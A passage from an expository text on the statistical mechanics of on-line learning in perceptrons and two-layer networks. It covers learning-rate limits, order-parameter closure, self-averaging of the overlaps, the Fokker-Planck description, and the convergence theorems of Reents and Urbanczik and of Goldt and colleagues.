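Gradient flow would give a rate of −2ηε, so the error would always fall faster at larger η. The error actually falls fastest at η = 1, at half the gradient-flow rate. It stays constant at η = 2 and grows above that. At η = 0.1 the two rates differ by only 5 percent. Mace and Coolen find a similar limit on η for the AdaTron rule, which corrects mistakes in proportion to |h|. Its error tends to 3/[η(3 − η)α], which is smallest at η = 1.5, and perfect classification becomes unstable at η = 3.

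### The critical step size

The squared update's contribution depends on how the step size shrinks as N grows. If the step size is s instead of η/N, the gradient part takes about 1/s examples to change the overlaps appreciably. Over those examples, the squared updates add about (1/s)·s²·N = sN to Q.

If the step size s is much smaller than 1/N, the product sN vanishes in the limit and only gradient descent on the average loss remains. If s = η/N, the product is η and the extra term remains too. If s is much larger than 1/N, the noise dominates the gradient. A step size of order 1/N is therefore critical, meaning that it is the largest for which noise and gradient stay comparable.

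Avoiding the extra term requires more examples. With N = 10,000, a step of 10⁻⁴ gives sN = 1 and requires about ten thousand examples per unit of progress. A step of 10⁻⁶ lowers sN to 0.01 but requires about a million. Straat and colleagues reach the same gradient-flow equations by first taking N to infinity, then letting η go to zero and measuring time by ηα.

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) calls the gradient part the "population drift" and the extra part the "population corrector", and proves this division for a broad class of problems. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (Veiga, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) calls them the "learning" and "variance" terms. The name "variance" fits especially well when the teacher's outputs contain random noise. Noise with mean zero drops out of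 E[f b] and E[f h] because these averages are linear in f. It remains in E[f²], so at a fixed learning rate it keeps disturbing a student that has otherwise learned the rule.

### Soft committee machines

The same calculation works for soft committee machines, the two-layer networks that Biehl and Schwarze introduced and Saad and Solla studied. The student's output is g(h₁) + … + g(h_K), and the teacher's is g(b₁) + … + g(b_M). Training changes only the vectors w₁, …, w_K. The function g(x) = erf(x/√2) is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. For positive x, it is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between −x and x.

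Gradient descent on half the squared difference between the outputs changes w_i by (η/N)·f_i·ξ, where

f_i = g′(h_i) · [Σ_m g(b_m) − Σ_j g(h_j)].

The bracket is the error in the output, and g′(h_i), the slope of g, measures how strongly unit i could have changed it. Taking scalar products as before gives the equations of Saad and Solla:

dR_im/dα = η E[f_i b_m],

dQ_ik/dα = η E[f_i h_k + f_k h_i] + η² E[f_i f_k].

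For K = M = 1, these equations have the same form as the perceptron equations. With several student vectors, the η² term also affects the overlap between any two of them, because both move along the same input.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two types of average to calculate, g′(u)·v·g(w) and g′(u)·g′(v)·g(w)·g(z), where each letter stands for one of the fields. *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, by Saad and Solla, gives both as explicit functions of the covariances. Two properties of the error function make this possible.

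The slope g′(u) = √(2/π)·exp(−u²/2) is a Gaussian function of u, so multiplying it by the Gaussian density of the fields gives another Gaussian density times the constant √(2/π)/√(1 + C_uu). In the new density, each covariance C_vw becomes C_vw − C_uv·C_uw/(1 + C_uu). An average containing a factor g′(u) can therefore be computed by dropping that factor, using the new covariances, and multiplying the result by the constant.

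In addition, g(x) is the average of sign(x + z) over an independent standard Gaussian number z. The average of g(u)·g(v) is thus an average of two signs, and the argument with the two wedges that gave the perceptron's error applies again. It yields

E[g(u) g(v)] = (2/π) · arcsin[C_uv/√((1 + C_uu)(1 + C_vv))],

which explains the arcsines in Saad and Solla's formula for the error. For the averages with three factors, integration by parts replaces v·g(w) by the covariance of v and w times g′(w), and the result is

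E[g′(u) v g(w)] = (2/π) · [C_vw − C_uv C_uw/(1 + C_uu)] / √[(1 + C_uu)(1 + C_ww) − C_uw²].

With one student unit and one teacher unit of length one, this formula gives

dR/dα = 2η/[π(1 + Q)] · [(1 + Q − R²)/√(2 + 2Q − R²) − R/√(1 + 2Q)].

At R = 0 and Q = 1, R rises at a rate of 0.32η and Q changes at a rate of −0.37η + 0.18η². At R = Q = 1, the student equals the teacher and both rates are zero.

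The average update closes on the order parameters even when its integrals have no closed formula. Straat and colleagues choose erf over the more common hyperbolic tangent because the two curves look alike and erf gives integrals that can be solved analytically. With the hyperbolic tangent, the averages would still depend only on the overlaps, but computing them would require numerical integration. For rectified linear units, they also give an explicit formula for the error.

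The η² term has the same effects here as in the linear rule. For K = M and perpendicular teacher vectors of length one, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, quote the largest learning rate at which the student still converges to the teacher:

η_max = √3·π/(M + 3/√5 − 1).

This is 4.1 for one unit and 1.6 for three. Every hidden unit responds to the same output error, so the same η makes a larger total correction when there are more units.

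Goldt and colleagues also added noise of variance σ² to the teacher's outputs and calculated the error that remains after long training. For a student with L more units than the teacher and a small learning rate, it is

ε = (σ²η/2π) · (L + M/√3).

Gradient flow would bring this error to zero, but at a finite learning rate each extra unit keeps picking up noise. If the teacher has four units, a student with eight ends up with 2.7 times the error of a student with four. The fuller formula, for learning rates that are not small, agreed with single training runs of networks with 784 inputs.

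### Why lengths and angles are enough

For Gaussian inputs, symmetry explains closure without computing any integrals. If the input components are independent and have equal variance, rotating or reflecting the input space leaves their distribution unchanged. When two student-teacher pairs have weight vectors with the same lengths and the same angles between them, some rotation or reflection maps one pair's vectors onto the other's. It also maps each input of the first pair to an equally likely input of the second, which produces the same fields and the same update of the overlaps. The average updates are therefore equal, so they depend only on the lengths and angles, which the overlaps specify completely.

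The argument holds at every N, not only in the large-N limit. The symmetry holds approximately when the inputs are ±1 and the weights are spread out. If the input components have unequal variances, even Gaussian inputs lack the symmetry, and the average update closes only with more order parameters.

The training rule must also preserve the symmetry. Mace and Coolen note that closure depends on their choice of rules, which move w along the input by an amount that depends only on the fields and the student's length. Weight decay that multiplies w by 1 − γ/N before each update also preserves closure. Straat and colleagues show that it adds −γR to the first equation and −2γQ to the second. Decay that instead shrinks every weight by the same fixed amount breaks closure, because it changes R in proportion to Σ_i B_i·sign(w_i). This sum depends on the choice of coordinate axes, and R and Q do not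 determine it.

In less symmetric problems, we also have to find order parameters that close. Ben Arous and colleagues define closure precisely: as N grows, the average rate of change must approach a single function of the order parameters for all weights whose order parameters lie in a bounded region. They suggest starting with the quantity of interest and adding whatever its equation requires. For the perceptron's error, this means starting with the angle and adding the student's length, and these two are enough. A two-layer network that classifies four clusters, arranged so that no straight boundary can separate the classes, requires 22 order parameters in their analysis.

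Closure means that the average update over the next input depends only on the current overlaps. Those overlaps are still random, as Reents and Urbanczik stress, because they depend on all earlier inputs. Averaging over the earlier inputs too does not immediately give closed equations for the mean overlaps, because the perceptron equations contain R/√Q, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The randomness of a single step is also not small compared with its mean. In the numerical example with 1000 inputs, the first update raises R by 0.0004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0006.

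## What self-averaging means and why fluctuations shrink

In the perceptron example with 1000 inputs, the noise in the first update is larger than the update's average effect on R. But over 1000 updates, the mean of R rises to 0.32 while the scatter between runs stays below 0.02, because the mean grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates and the scatter grows at most as the square root of that number. This is why a single training run of a large network stays close to the average over all runs.

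### Relative variance

Take a random system of size N and measure some quantity X in it. For a student network, X could be the overlap R after αN examples, and the randomness comes from the examples and the starting weights. X is self-averaging if its variance becomes negligible compared with its squared mean:

Var(X)/(E X)² → 0 as N grows.

Here E averages over complete training runs, not only over the next input as before.

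Dividing the variance by the squared mean makes the condition suitable for quantities that grow with N, such as the energy of a magnet. Overlaps stay of order one, so for them the condition usually means that the variance vanishes as N grows. When an overlap has mean zero, the ratio is undefined and the variance itself must be the criterion. For example, if the starting weights are random, R has mean zero and standard deviation √(Q/N).

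In the theory of disordered magnets, the logarithm of the partition function Z self-averages, but Z itself does not. Z is the sum of e^(−energy/temperature) over all arrangements of the atoms. Suppose the N atoms do not interact, each can point up or down, and each sits in its own frozen random field. Then Z is a product of N factors, one per atom. Let each factor be 2 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the field.

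The logarithm of Z is a sum of N independent terms, so its relative scatter shrinks like 1/√N. For N = 100, ln Z is 104.0 ± 3.5, a relative scatter of 3.3 percent. Z itself has mean 3¹⁰⁰, but its value in a typical sample is about 1/360 of that, because rare samples with unusually many factors of 4 dominate the mean. The relative variance of Z is (10/9)^N − 1, which grows exponentially with N and is about 38,000 for N = 100. The average of Z is therefore far from its value in almost every sample, so physicists average ln Z instead, which also gives the free energy.

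Overlaps self-average, as ln Z does, because they are sums of many small contributions. Random factors that multiply from step to step can instead produce a quantity like Z, whose mean is dominated by rare cases. In Reents and Urbanczik's example without a teacher, nearly every run follows the deterministic curve, but rare runs make the mean of Q diverge.

### Kinds of convergence

"X approaches x" can have two meanings. Convergence in mean square requires the average of (X − x)² to vanish. Convergence in probability requires only that, for any fixed tolerance, the probability that X differs from x by more than that tolerance vanishes. For example, if X equals N with probability 1/N and zero otherwise, then as N grows X converges to zero in probability but not in mean square, since its mean stays at 1 and its variance grows like N.

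In the other direction, mean-square convergence implies convergence in probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that X differs from its mean by more than δ is at most Var(X)/δ². Convergence in probability is enough for a prediction about one training run, and *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* asserts it for the overlaps of its students.

Convergence in distribution is weaker still, requiring only that the histogram of X over many runs approaches a fixed shape as the system grows. If that shape is a spike at one value, this is equivalent to convergence in probability to that value. Otherwise, X stays random however large the system is.

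A sum of many random terms can have a Gaussian distribution without self-averaging. The local field h of a new input is a sum of N random terms of size about 1/√N, so its standard deviation stays of order one. Its distribution approaches a Gaussian with variance Q as N grows. The overlap R self-averages because its random part is a sum of αN terms of size about 1/N, so its standard deviation falls like 1/√N.

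### Adding up the noise

To make this precise, split each change of R into its average given the current weights and a remainder:

change in R = (η/N) · E[f b] + (η/N) · ζ, with ζ = f b − E[f b],

where E again averages over the next input. The new input is independent of everything that came before, so ζ has mean zero whatever the earlier examples were. The remainders of different steps are then uncorrelated, and their variances add. If v is a typical value of the variance of ζ, the total variance after αN steps is about

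αN · η²v/N² = η²αv/N.

The standard deviation is of order N^(−1/2). The small step alone would not ensure this, because αN remainders of size η/N would add up to a finite amount of order ηα if they all had the same sign.

The squared length of the input, |ξ|², also adds noise to Q. For Gaussian inputs, |ξ|²/N has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/N), so it adds only a term of order N^(−3/2) to the noise of each step. For ±1 inputs, it adds no noise.

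Early deviations also change the later average updates. If a small change in the overlaps changes their average rates of change by at most L times as much, a deviation can grow by at most a factor e^(Lα) up to learning time α. This factor does not depend on N, so at any fixed α the deviation still vanishes like 1/√N. But the factor can be very large when training starts near an unstable fixed point. A proof also needs conditions under which L exists.

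Mace and Coolen first use a shortcut. They sum the changes over a block of ℓ examples, let N go to infinity with ℓ fixed, and only then let ℓ grow. With N = 10,000 and ℓ = 100, learning time advances by only 0.01, so the overlaps barely move, but the average of f·b over the block already has a tenth of the scatter of a single value. The derivation treats the weights as constant within a block, an assumption Mace and Coolen call "not entirely satisfactory" because the field is a sum of N terms and small changes in all the weights could add up.

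Self-averaging lets us replace R and Q by their means, but it doesn't let us do the same for the fields of a single example. Mace and Coolen show the difference by comparing two ways of keeping the student's length constant under the perceptron rule. In the first, the learning rate follows a smooth schedule that makes the average change in Q zero. In the second, the learning rate is 2|h| for each misclassified example, which leaves Q exactly unchanged at every step.

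Q has the same constant value in both cases, but the error falls as 4/(πα), or about 1.27/α, in the first case and as 1.5/α in the second. This difference remains as N goes to infinity. Setting η = 2|h| makes the correction depend on the current example's field, which turns the perceptron rule into the AdaTron rule with learning rate 2.

### The Hebbian rule at finite N

For the Hebbian rule we can calculate the fluctuations exactly. Each update raises R by (η/N)·|b|. The sizes |b| are independent from one example to the next, and for Gaussian inputs their variance is 1 − 2/π. For a student that starts from zero, R therefore scatters around its limiting value ηα√(2/π) with

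variance of R = η²α(1 − 2/π)/N.

At η = 1 and α = 10, R is 7.98 ± 0.19 for N = 100 and 7.98 ± 0.019 for N = 10,000. Having 100 times as many inputs reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 10. For N = 10,000, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability of R differing from its mean by more than 0.1 is at most 3.6 percent. The actual probability is below one in a million, because the sum is close to Gaussian and 0.1 is more than five standard deviations.

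The part of w perpendicular to the teacher has N − 1 independent Gaussian components, each with variance η²α/N, so its squared length has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/N). Combining this part with the part along the teacher gives the student's length and error.

| N | R | Q | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.98 ± 0.19 | 73.6 ± 3.4 | 11.93% ± 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.98 ± 0.06 | 73.7 ± 1.1 | 12.00% ± 0.26 |
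| 10,000 | 7.98 ± 0.019 | 73.7 ± 0.34 | 12.01% ± 0.08 |
| Limit | 7.98 | 73.7 | 12.01% |

The values are for η = 1 and α = 10, and the scatter of the error is in percentage points. At finite N, the error scatters between runs by an amount of order 1/√N, and its mean over runs shifts by an amount of order 1/N. At N = 100, the scatter is 0.8 points and the shift is 0.08 points. Averaging about a hundred runs would reduce the scatter of the mean to the size of the shift.

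### Single weights stay random

By the same calculation, if all the teacher's weights equal 1/√N, each student weight is the sum of a signal R/√N and a noise term with standard deviation η√(α/N). For N = 10,000 and α = 10, this gives 0.080 ± 0.032. The noise is 40 percent of the signal for every large N, because both shrink like 1/√N. A single weight multiplied by √N converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean 7.98 and standard deviation 3.16.

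Two students trained on separate streams of examples from the same teacher have matching signals, but their noise vectors are independent and almost perpendicular. The scalar product of the two weight vectors is therefore close to R² = 63.7, while each has squared length 73.7, so the angle between them is about 30 degrees. With 10,000 inputs, each student's error is within about 0.1 percentage points of the 12 percent that the overlaps predict. The overlaps don't predict which inputs a student gets wrong, and the two students give different answers on 17 percent of inputs.

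### Small steps in a network of fixed size

Training also becomes deterministic if N stays fixed and the step size shrinks, but then the individual weights lose their randomness too. For small steps, the weights follow gradient descent on the average loss, plus Gaussian fluctuations proportional to the square root of the step size. *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, by Leen, Schottky and Saad, compares this approach with the one based on order parameters.

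When noise of variance σ² is added to the teacher's outputs under the linear rule f = b − h, each weight fluctuates with a variance of about sσ²/2 after long training with a small step size s. At fixed N, this variance vanishes as s goes to zero. With s = η/N, it also vanishes as N grows, but the sum over all N weights stays at about ησ²/2. The weight vector therefore keeps a finite amount of noise in the high-dimensional limit, and only the total amount of that noise becomes deterministic.

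The two approaches agree where both apply, for instance when the learning rate falls as η₀/α in a large network. With this schedule, the small-step theory predicts that the squared weight error falls as 1/α only if η₀ exceeds 1/(2G), where G is the curvature of the average loss at its minimum. Leen and colleagues find the corresponding threshold from the order-parameter equations. For a student and teacher with one erf unit each, it is √3π/4, about 1.36, which equals 1/(2G) for the curvature perpendicular to the teacher, G = 2/(√3π).

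### The Fokker–Planck equation

We can follow the probability distribution P of the overlaps over all runs instead of following one run. Mace and Coolen derive an equation for P in three steps.

First, they let the updates happen at random times, so that the number of updates up to time α is Poisson-distributed with mean αN. This turns the step-by-step process into a differential equation that is exact at every N. It also introduces a small uncertainty in the number of updates that have taken place, of order N^(−1/2) on the scale of α.

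Second, they expand the change in each overlap in powers of the change in w. One update moves w by a distance of order N^(−1/2), so third-order terms contribute at most N^(−3/2) per update, or N^(−1/2) per unit of α. This estimate holds for quantities to which all coordinates contribute comparably, such as R when the teacher's weights are all of order 1/√N.

Third, they keep the first two orders. Writing x₁ = R and x₂ = Q, the result is the Fokker–Planck equation

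∂P/∂α = −Σ_i ∂(F_i P)/∂x_i + ½ Σ_ij ∂²(G_ij P)/∂x_i∂x_j.

The drift terms F_i are the right-hand sides of the deterministic equations. They move the distribution without spreading it. The diffusion terms spread it, and for the two overlaps they are

G_RR = (η²/N) E[f²b²],

G_RQ = (2η²/N) E[f²hb],

G_QQ = (4η²/N) E[f²h²].

All three are of order 1/N as long as the averages are finite. As N → ∞, only the drift remains, so a distribution that starts concentrated at a single point stays that way and moves along the solution of dx_i/dα = F_i. For a single weight multiplied by √N, the same formula gives a diffusion term of about η²E[f²], which does not shrink with N. This is consistent with the random weights under the Hebbian rule.

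In *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I*, Coolen and Saad use this equation to separate two of the claims behind the deterministic description, determinism and closure. The overlaps become deterministic when their diffusion terms vanish. Closure requires that the drift depend on time only through the overlaps and externally set quantities such as a learning-rate schedule. When training reuses a limited set of examples, the diffusion terms of R and Q still vanish, so R and Q remain deterministic, but they no longer determine their own drift.

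The diffusion terms are enough to prove that the spread vanishes, but they do not give its exact size. For the Hebbian rule, G_RR is η²/N, which implies a variance of η²α/N. At N = 100 and α = 10, this gives a standard deviation of 0.32, but the correct value is 0.19. The excess comes from the random number of updates. Batch learning, where each step uses the average update over all examples, has no randomness, yet the same derivation gives it a diffusion term of (η²/N)(E[f b])². Subtracting this term from G_RR leaves (η²/N)·Var(f b), which gives the correct 0.19.

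The diffusion of Q needs a further correction. The expansion omits terms that Mace and Coolen bound only by N^(−1/2), a bound larger than the 1/N terms they keep. One of the omitted terms comes from the squared step η²f² and is the same size as the terms in G_QQ.

### The size of the fluctuations

For the exact size to leading order, write each overlap as its deterministic value plus a deviation of order 1/√N. Near a smooth trajectory the deviations are approximately Gaussian, because they are sums of many small and uncorrelated contributions. Let C be N times their covariance matrix. It obeys

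dC/dα = A C + C Aᵀ + D.

The matrix A contains the derivatives of the drift, A_ij = ∂F_i/∂x_j, at the current point of the trajectory. It describes how the average updates amplify or damp existing deviations. The one-step changes, multiplied by N, are ηfb for R and 2ηfh + η²f² for Q. D is the covariance matrix of these rescaled changes and describes the new noise per unit of α.

Under the Hebbian rule, the drift of R is constant, so the relevant entries of A are zero and the equation gives C_RR = η²α(1 − 2/π), as in the direct calculation. In general, C stays bounded if A damps deviations, but grows exponentially along any direction in which A amplifies them.

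The linear rule with noisy teacher outputs is a stable example. Its error ε, measured against the teacher's noise-free output, settles at

ε* = ησ²/(2(2 − η))

for any η between 0 and 2. Near this value the average updates damp deviations at the rate η(2 − η), and the new noise is D = 4η(2 − η)ε*². Setting dC/dα to zero gives C = 2ε*², so the relative standard deviation of the error is √(2/N). That is 14 percent for N = 100 and 1.4 percent for N = 10,000. The learning rate drops out because the N weight errors behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The learning rate sets their size, but the relative scatter of the sum of their squares depends only on how many there are.

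Without noise in the teacher's outputs, ε falls exponentially and its fluctuations fall slightly more slowly. The same equation gives a relative variance of 2η²(2 − η)²α/N. At η = 1, α = 10 and N = 1000, the error has dropped by a factor of about 22,000 and varies by about 14 percent between runs. On a linear plot the runs lie on top of each other near zero, while on a logarithmic plot they visibly separate.

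The noisy linear rule also shows how self-averaging differs from averaging over time. With 100 inputs, the error of one trained network fluctuates around its mean by 14 percent, and at η = 1 a deviation decays over roughly 100 further examples. Averaging the error over many thousands of examples therefore removes most of the fluctuation. This works even with ten inputs, where the long-time average at η = 1 is a definite number 25 percent above ε*, although the error at any one moment is still random. In a large network, a single measurement at any moment is close to the mean, even early in training, when R and Q change too quickly for a long time average to be useful.

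### Evidence from finite networks

The size at which the limiting theory becomes accurate depends on the problem. In *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, Sollich calculated this size for a linear student trained by gradient descent on a fixed set of αN examples, with weight decay of strength λ. The proof of self-averaging is similar in structure to the one for on-line learning, though this setting is not on-line. The proof tracks the response function, a normalised trace of an inverse matrix built from the training inputs, which determines the average error.

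Sollich adds the training examples one at a time. Each example changes the response function by about 1/N, with a random part of order N^(−3/2). Even if all the random parts had the same sign, αN of them would add up to order N^(−1/2), which is enough to prove self-averaging. They are only weakly correlated, so their total is of order 1/N. For the case without weight decay, Sollich cites work with Barber and Saad in which the leading term in the variance of the response function is also of order 1/N².

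The average error after long training has a correction of order 1/N. Sollich defines a critical size N_c as the ratio of the coefficient of this correction to the limiting error, so that the relative correction is about N_c/N. For every noise level and every strength of weight decay, N_c is at most

1/(1 − α) for α < 1,

(3α + 1)/[α(α − 1)] for α > 1.

N_c is therefore below 5 if α is less than 0.8 or more than 1.72, and a network with 500 inputs then has a correction of at most about 1 percent. The bound becomes large near α = 1, where there are as many examples as weights, and is 100 at α = 0.99. Weight decay reduces N_c, which is below one third for λ above 2. Sollich concludes that the limit can describe systems with a few tens or hundreds of inputs, and contrasts this with a common suspicion that statistical physics needs about 10²³ components.

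Finite size also slows training in this model. The speed of the final approach depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix. The eigenvalues spread over a wider range at finite N than in the limit, so the smallest one is lower.

For on-line learning, most of the evidence comes from simulations. Mace and Coolen's runs with 1000 inputs matched the theory for the Hebbian, perceptron and AdaTron rules. This fits the calculated scatter for the Hebbian rule. At N = 1000 and α = 10, that scatter is about a quarter of a percentage point, which is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 50 percent.

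Straat and colleagues found close agreement at N = 100 for curves averaged over runs, using a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer of two adjustable prototypes. They changed the proportions of the two classes during training, either gradually, abruptly or periodically. In the gradual case, the share of one class rose from 50 to 80 percent by α = 200. The agreement held with and without weight decay. Averaged curves can agree this closely at N = 100 even if single runs scatter visibly. In the Hebbian example at the same N, the mean error is ten times closer to the limit than the error of a typical single run.

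Recent work reports similar agreement in more complicated models. Mignacco and Mori find excellent agreement at moderate N for networks trained with varying learning rates, data orderings and other schedules. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* tests this on single runs. Its inputs have four positions with 1000 features each, and learning time is the number of examples divided by 1000. One student applies the same three weight vectors at every position, and the other has three separate vectors for each position.

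The first student has 12 distinct overlaps and the second has 102, and all of them fluctuate. Even so, the errors of single simulated runs follow the predicted curves for both students, whether the four positions are independent or have a correlation of 0.5.

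## The proofs and the conditions they need

The estimate that fluctuations shrink like 1/√N relies on two assumptions: a small deviation in the overlaps changes their average rates of change by at most a proportional amount, and the noise of a single step has a bounded variance. Neither assumption holds everywhere. For example, the perceptron equations contain R/√Q, which is undefined when all weights are zero. In 1998 Reents and Urbanczik supplied the missing proof of self-averaging, under conditions on the learning rule, the inputs and the starting point.

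### Three conditions

The theorem covers every rule that adds f(J, ξ)/N to a list of weights J, where each input ξ is independent of the earlier ones. The order parameters X are a fixed number of scalar products formed from J. To include R = w·B, Reents and Urbanczik append the teacher's weights to J as fixed entries. For a learning rate that varies with α, they append an entry that tracks α by growing by 1/N with each example.

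One example changes X by F/N, where F includes the contribution of the squared step. As N grows, the average of F over the next input has to approach a function G(X), and the deterministic curve x(α) solves dx/dα = G(x). The theorem has three further conditions, with one constant C that does not depend on N:

1. Lipschitz drift: in some neighbourhood of the curve, |G(X) − G(Y)| is at most C|X − Y|.
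2. Convergence: the starting overlaps differ from x(0) by less than l(N), and the average of F differs from G(X) by less than h(N) for all weights whose overlaps lie in the neighbourhood. Both l and h vanish as N grows.
3. Limited growth: the average of |F|² is below C²(|X| + 1)² for all weights, not only for those near the curve.

The perceptron rule with Gaussian inputs satisfies these conditions if the student starts with a non-zero length. Its drift is Lipschitz except at Q = 0 and at R = √Q, where student and teacher point the same way and the slope of the arccosine becomes infinite. The curve approaches perfect alignment only as α goes to infinity, so the drift remains Lipschitz along it over a finite learning time. Random starting weights make the initial R of order 1/√N, which sets l(N), and h(N) is of order 1/N. The growth condition involves the square of |ξ|², so the inputs need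 finite fourth moments. Reents and Urbanczik note that the conditions also hold for the multilayer networks of Saad and Solla with Gaussian inputs, unless the weights start at zero.

The convergence condition must hold for every weight vector with the given overlaps. With ±1 inputs, a student whose weights are concentrated on a few coordinates can have the same R and Q as one whose weights are spread over many, but a different average update, so no single function G gives the average update for both. The theorem then applies only if training keeps the weights spread out, which Gheissari and Jagannath later proved for smooth losses.

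### A recursion for the variance

The proof follows the deviation D = X − x(α) between the random overlaps and the curve. Let v be the average of |D|² over all runs. It measures both the scatter between runs and any shift of their mean away from the curve. If the curve itself moves by g/N during one step, D changes by (F − g)/N, and therefore

new v = v + (2/N) · E[D·(F − g)] + (1/N²) · E|F − g|².

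The first correction has αN terms of order 1/N, so their sum might not vanish as N grows. But D depends only on earlier inputs, so we can average F over the new input before multiplying by D. This leaves the difference between g and the average of F, which Reents and Urbanczik bound separately for runs near the curve and runs far from it.

Near the curve, the difference has three sources:

- The average of F misses G(X) by at most h(N).
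- G(X) differs from G(x) by at most C|D|, by the Lipschitz condition.
- G(x) differs from g by at most C²/N, because the curve bends very little during one step.

Since the average of |D| is at most √v, these runs contribute no more than (h + C²/N)√v + Cv to the average of D·(F − g).

At distances above some fixed ε from the curve, the Lipschitz condition does not apply, but the growth condition still keeps the average of F below a multiple of |D| + 1. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, runs with |D| above ε contribute at most v/ε to the average of |D|. These runs therefore also add at most a constant times v. Without the growth condition, a few of them could add any amount.

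The growth condition also limits the last term of the recursion. Collecting everything, v increases in one step by at most

(A/N) · [v + h√v + (1 + √v + v)/N],

where A depends only on C and ε. Summing over αN steps gives

v ≤ 4(1/N + l² + h²) · exp(4Aα).

The three terms in the bracket come from the noise of single steps, the error in the starting values, and the error in the average update. An error h of order 1/√N, typical of the central limit theorem, contributes only order 1/N after squaring, so it does not slow the convergence.

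The result carries over to quantities computed from the overlaps, such as the angle between student and teacher. A Lipschitz function of the overlaps self-averages in the same sense, and a function that is only continuous still converges in probability.

### The exponential factor

At a fixed learning time, the bound vanishes like 1/N when l and h are at most of order 1/√N. At fixed N, it grows by a factor e^(4A) with every unit of α and becomes useless when α reaches about (ln N)/(4A). Keeping the same guarantee for twice as long requires roughly squaring N. The theorem therefore covers any fixed learning time if N is large enough, but it doesn't cover unlimited training at fixed N.

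The constants are also far too large for the bound to be a useful estimate at finite N. For the perceptron run tabulated earlier, starting at R = 0 and Q = 1, the proof gives an A above 20. The exponential factor then exceeds 10³⁴ at α = 1, although simulations with 1000 inputs already lie on the theoretical curve.

The bound is pessimistic because the proof treats every deviation as growing, for the whole run, at the fastest rate possible anywhere near the curve. Many rules don't make deviations grow this fast. Under the Hebbian rule, the variance of R grows only in proportion to α, and under the noisy linear rule, the average updates damp deviations. An exponential factor is realistic only where the average updates push nearby runs apart.

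### A mean that diverges

The random walk introduced earlier, in which rare runs drive the mean to infinity, violates the growth condition. Its steps are (Q − 1)ξ/N, with ξ Gaussian. Far from the origin, the average change of Q, (Q − 1)²/N, is proportional to Q², but the condition allows at most a multiple of Q.

The deterministic equation is dQ/dα = (Q − 1)². Starting from Q = 0, its solution is Q = α/(1 + α), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If Q starts above 1, the solution becomes infinite at α = 1/(Q(0) − 1). A run that starts at Q = 0 can move above 1 if its first step is large enough.

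With N = 100, the first step usually gives Q a value of about 0.01. Q exceeds 201 only if |ξ|² exceeds about two million instead of its usual 100, which has a probability of about 10^(−436,000). In those runs, the average of (Q − 1)/N at least squares with every later step, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and so on. After 21 more steps it is above 10^(631,000), which more than compensates for the small probability. The mean of Q over all runs at α = 0.22 is therefore above 10^(195,000), while the deterministic curve has reached 0.18.

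Simulations would not show this, because practically every run follows the curve. Reents and Urbanczik prove convergence in probability without the growth condition by changing the rule so that it stops updating once the overlaps leave a neighbourhood of the curve. The modified rule satisfies all three conditions, so its runs stay close to the curve, and the probability that they reach the edge of the neighbourhood vanishes. Until a run reaches the edge, the original rule makes the same updates on the same inputs, so it also stays close to the curve, except on a set of input sequences whose probability vanishes.

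The growth condition is thus needed only for statements about averages over runs.

### A first step that decides the outcome

The Lipschitz condition is harder to drop. It fails for the perceptron rule when the student starts with zero weights, because R/√Q can take any value between −1 and 1 arbitrarily close to that point. Simulations with Gaussian inputs suggest that the rule still self-averages from this start, so the condition is not necessary. But Reents and Urbanczik constructed another input distribution for which self-averaging fails, even though the deterministic equations differ only by a factor in the speed.

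In their example, each input is an ordinary Gaussian vector with probability one half. Otherwise it is the fixed vector B/N, which points along the teacher and has length 1/N. An update on this short vector moves the student by at most η/N², so αN such updates move it by at most ηα/N and contribute nothing to the deterministic equations. Since half of the inputs have no effect, the overlaps should follow the usual curve at half the speed.

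Now start from w = 0, with the convention that the sign of zero is zero. The outcome depends on the first input:

- If it is B/N, the student becomes a tiny vector that points exactly along the teacher. It classifies every later input correctly, so the perceptron rule never changes it again, and its error stays at zero.
- If it is Gaussian, the student acquires a small positive overlap R. The perceptron rule never lowers R, so the student always classifies B/N correctly and ignores it. Its overlaps follow the usual curve at half the speed.

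Each outcome has probability one half for every N. The mean of R over all runs therefore lies halfway between the two, and no run is near it.

With 1000 inputs and η = 1, the decisive update has a length of less than one millionth. It would turn a student of length 0.1 by less than a thousandth of a degree, but it completely determines the direction of a student of length zero. Reents and Urbanczik admit that the example is artificial, but they conclude from it that much weaker conditions than theirs would be hard to state in an easily checked form, because without the Lipschitz condition self-averaging can depend on minute details of the inputs.

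### Two-layer networks

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved a convergence theorem specifically for students and teachers with a fixed number of hidden units. It allows training of both layers. The order parameters are then the overlaps together with the second-layer weights. The theorem has the following assumptions:

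- The inputs have independent standard Gaussian components, and any noise in the teacher's outputs is Gaussian too.
- The activation function g is bounded, and so are its first and second derivatives.
- The starting values of the order parameters are fixed numbers, not random ones.
- The learning rates, the noise level and the numbers of hidden units stay finite as N grows.

The error function meets the assumption on g. Linear units and ReLUs do not, because their outputs are unbounded, although Goldt and colleagues also study such networks. Under these assumptions, for every step up to learning time T,

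E|X − x(α)| ≤ C(T)/√N.

Taking the square root of Reents and Urbanczik's variance bound gives the same rate. The rate applies to each learning time separately, and C(T) may again grow quickly with T.

For the final part of the proof, Goldt and colleagues borrow a method from Wang, Hu and Lu's *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN* (2018). A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of a generator that produces artificial data and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real data. Wang, Hu and Lu write the change of the order parameters in one step as

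G(X)/N + ρ + δ.

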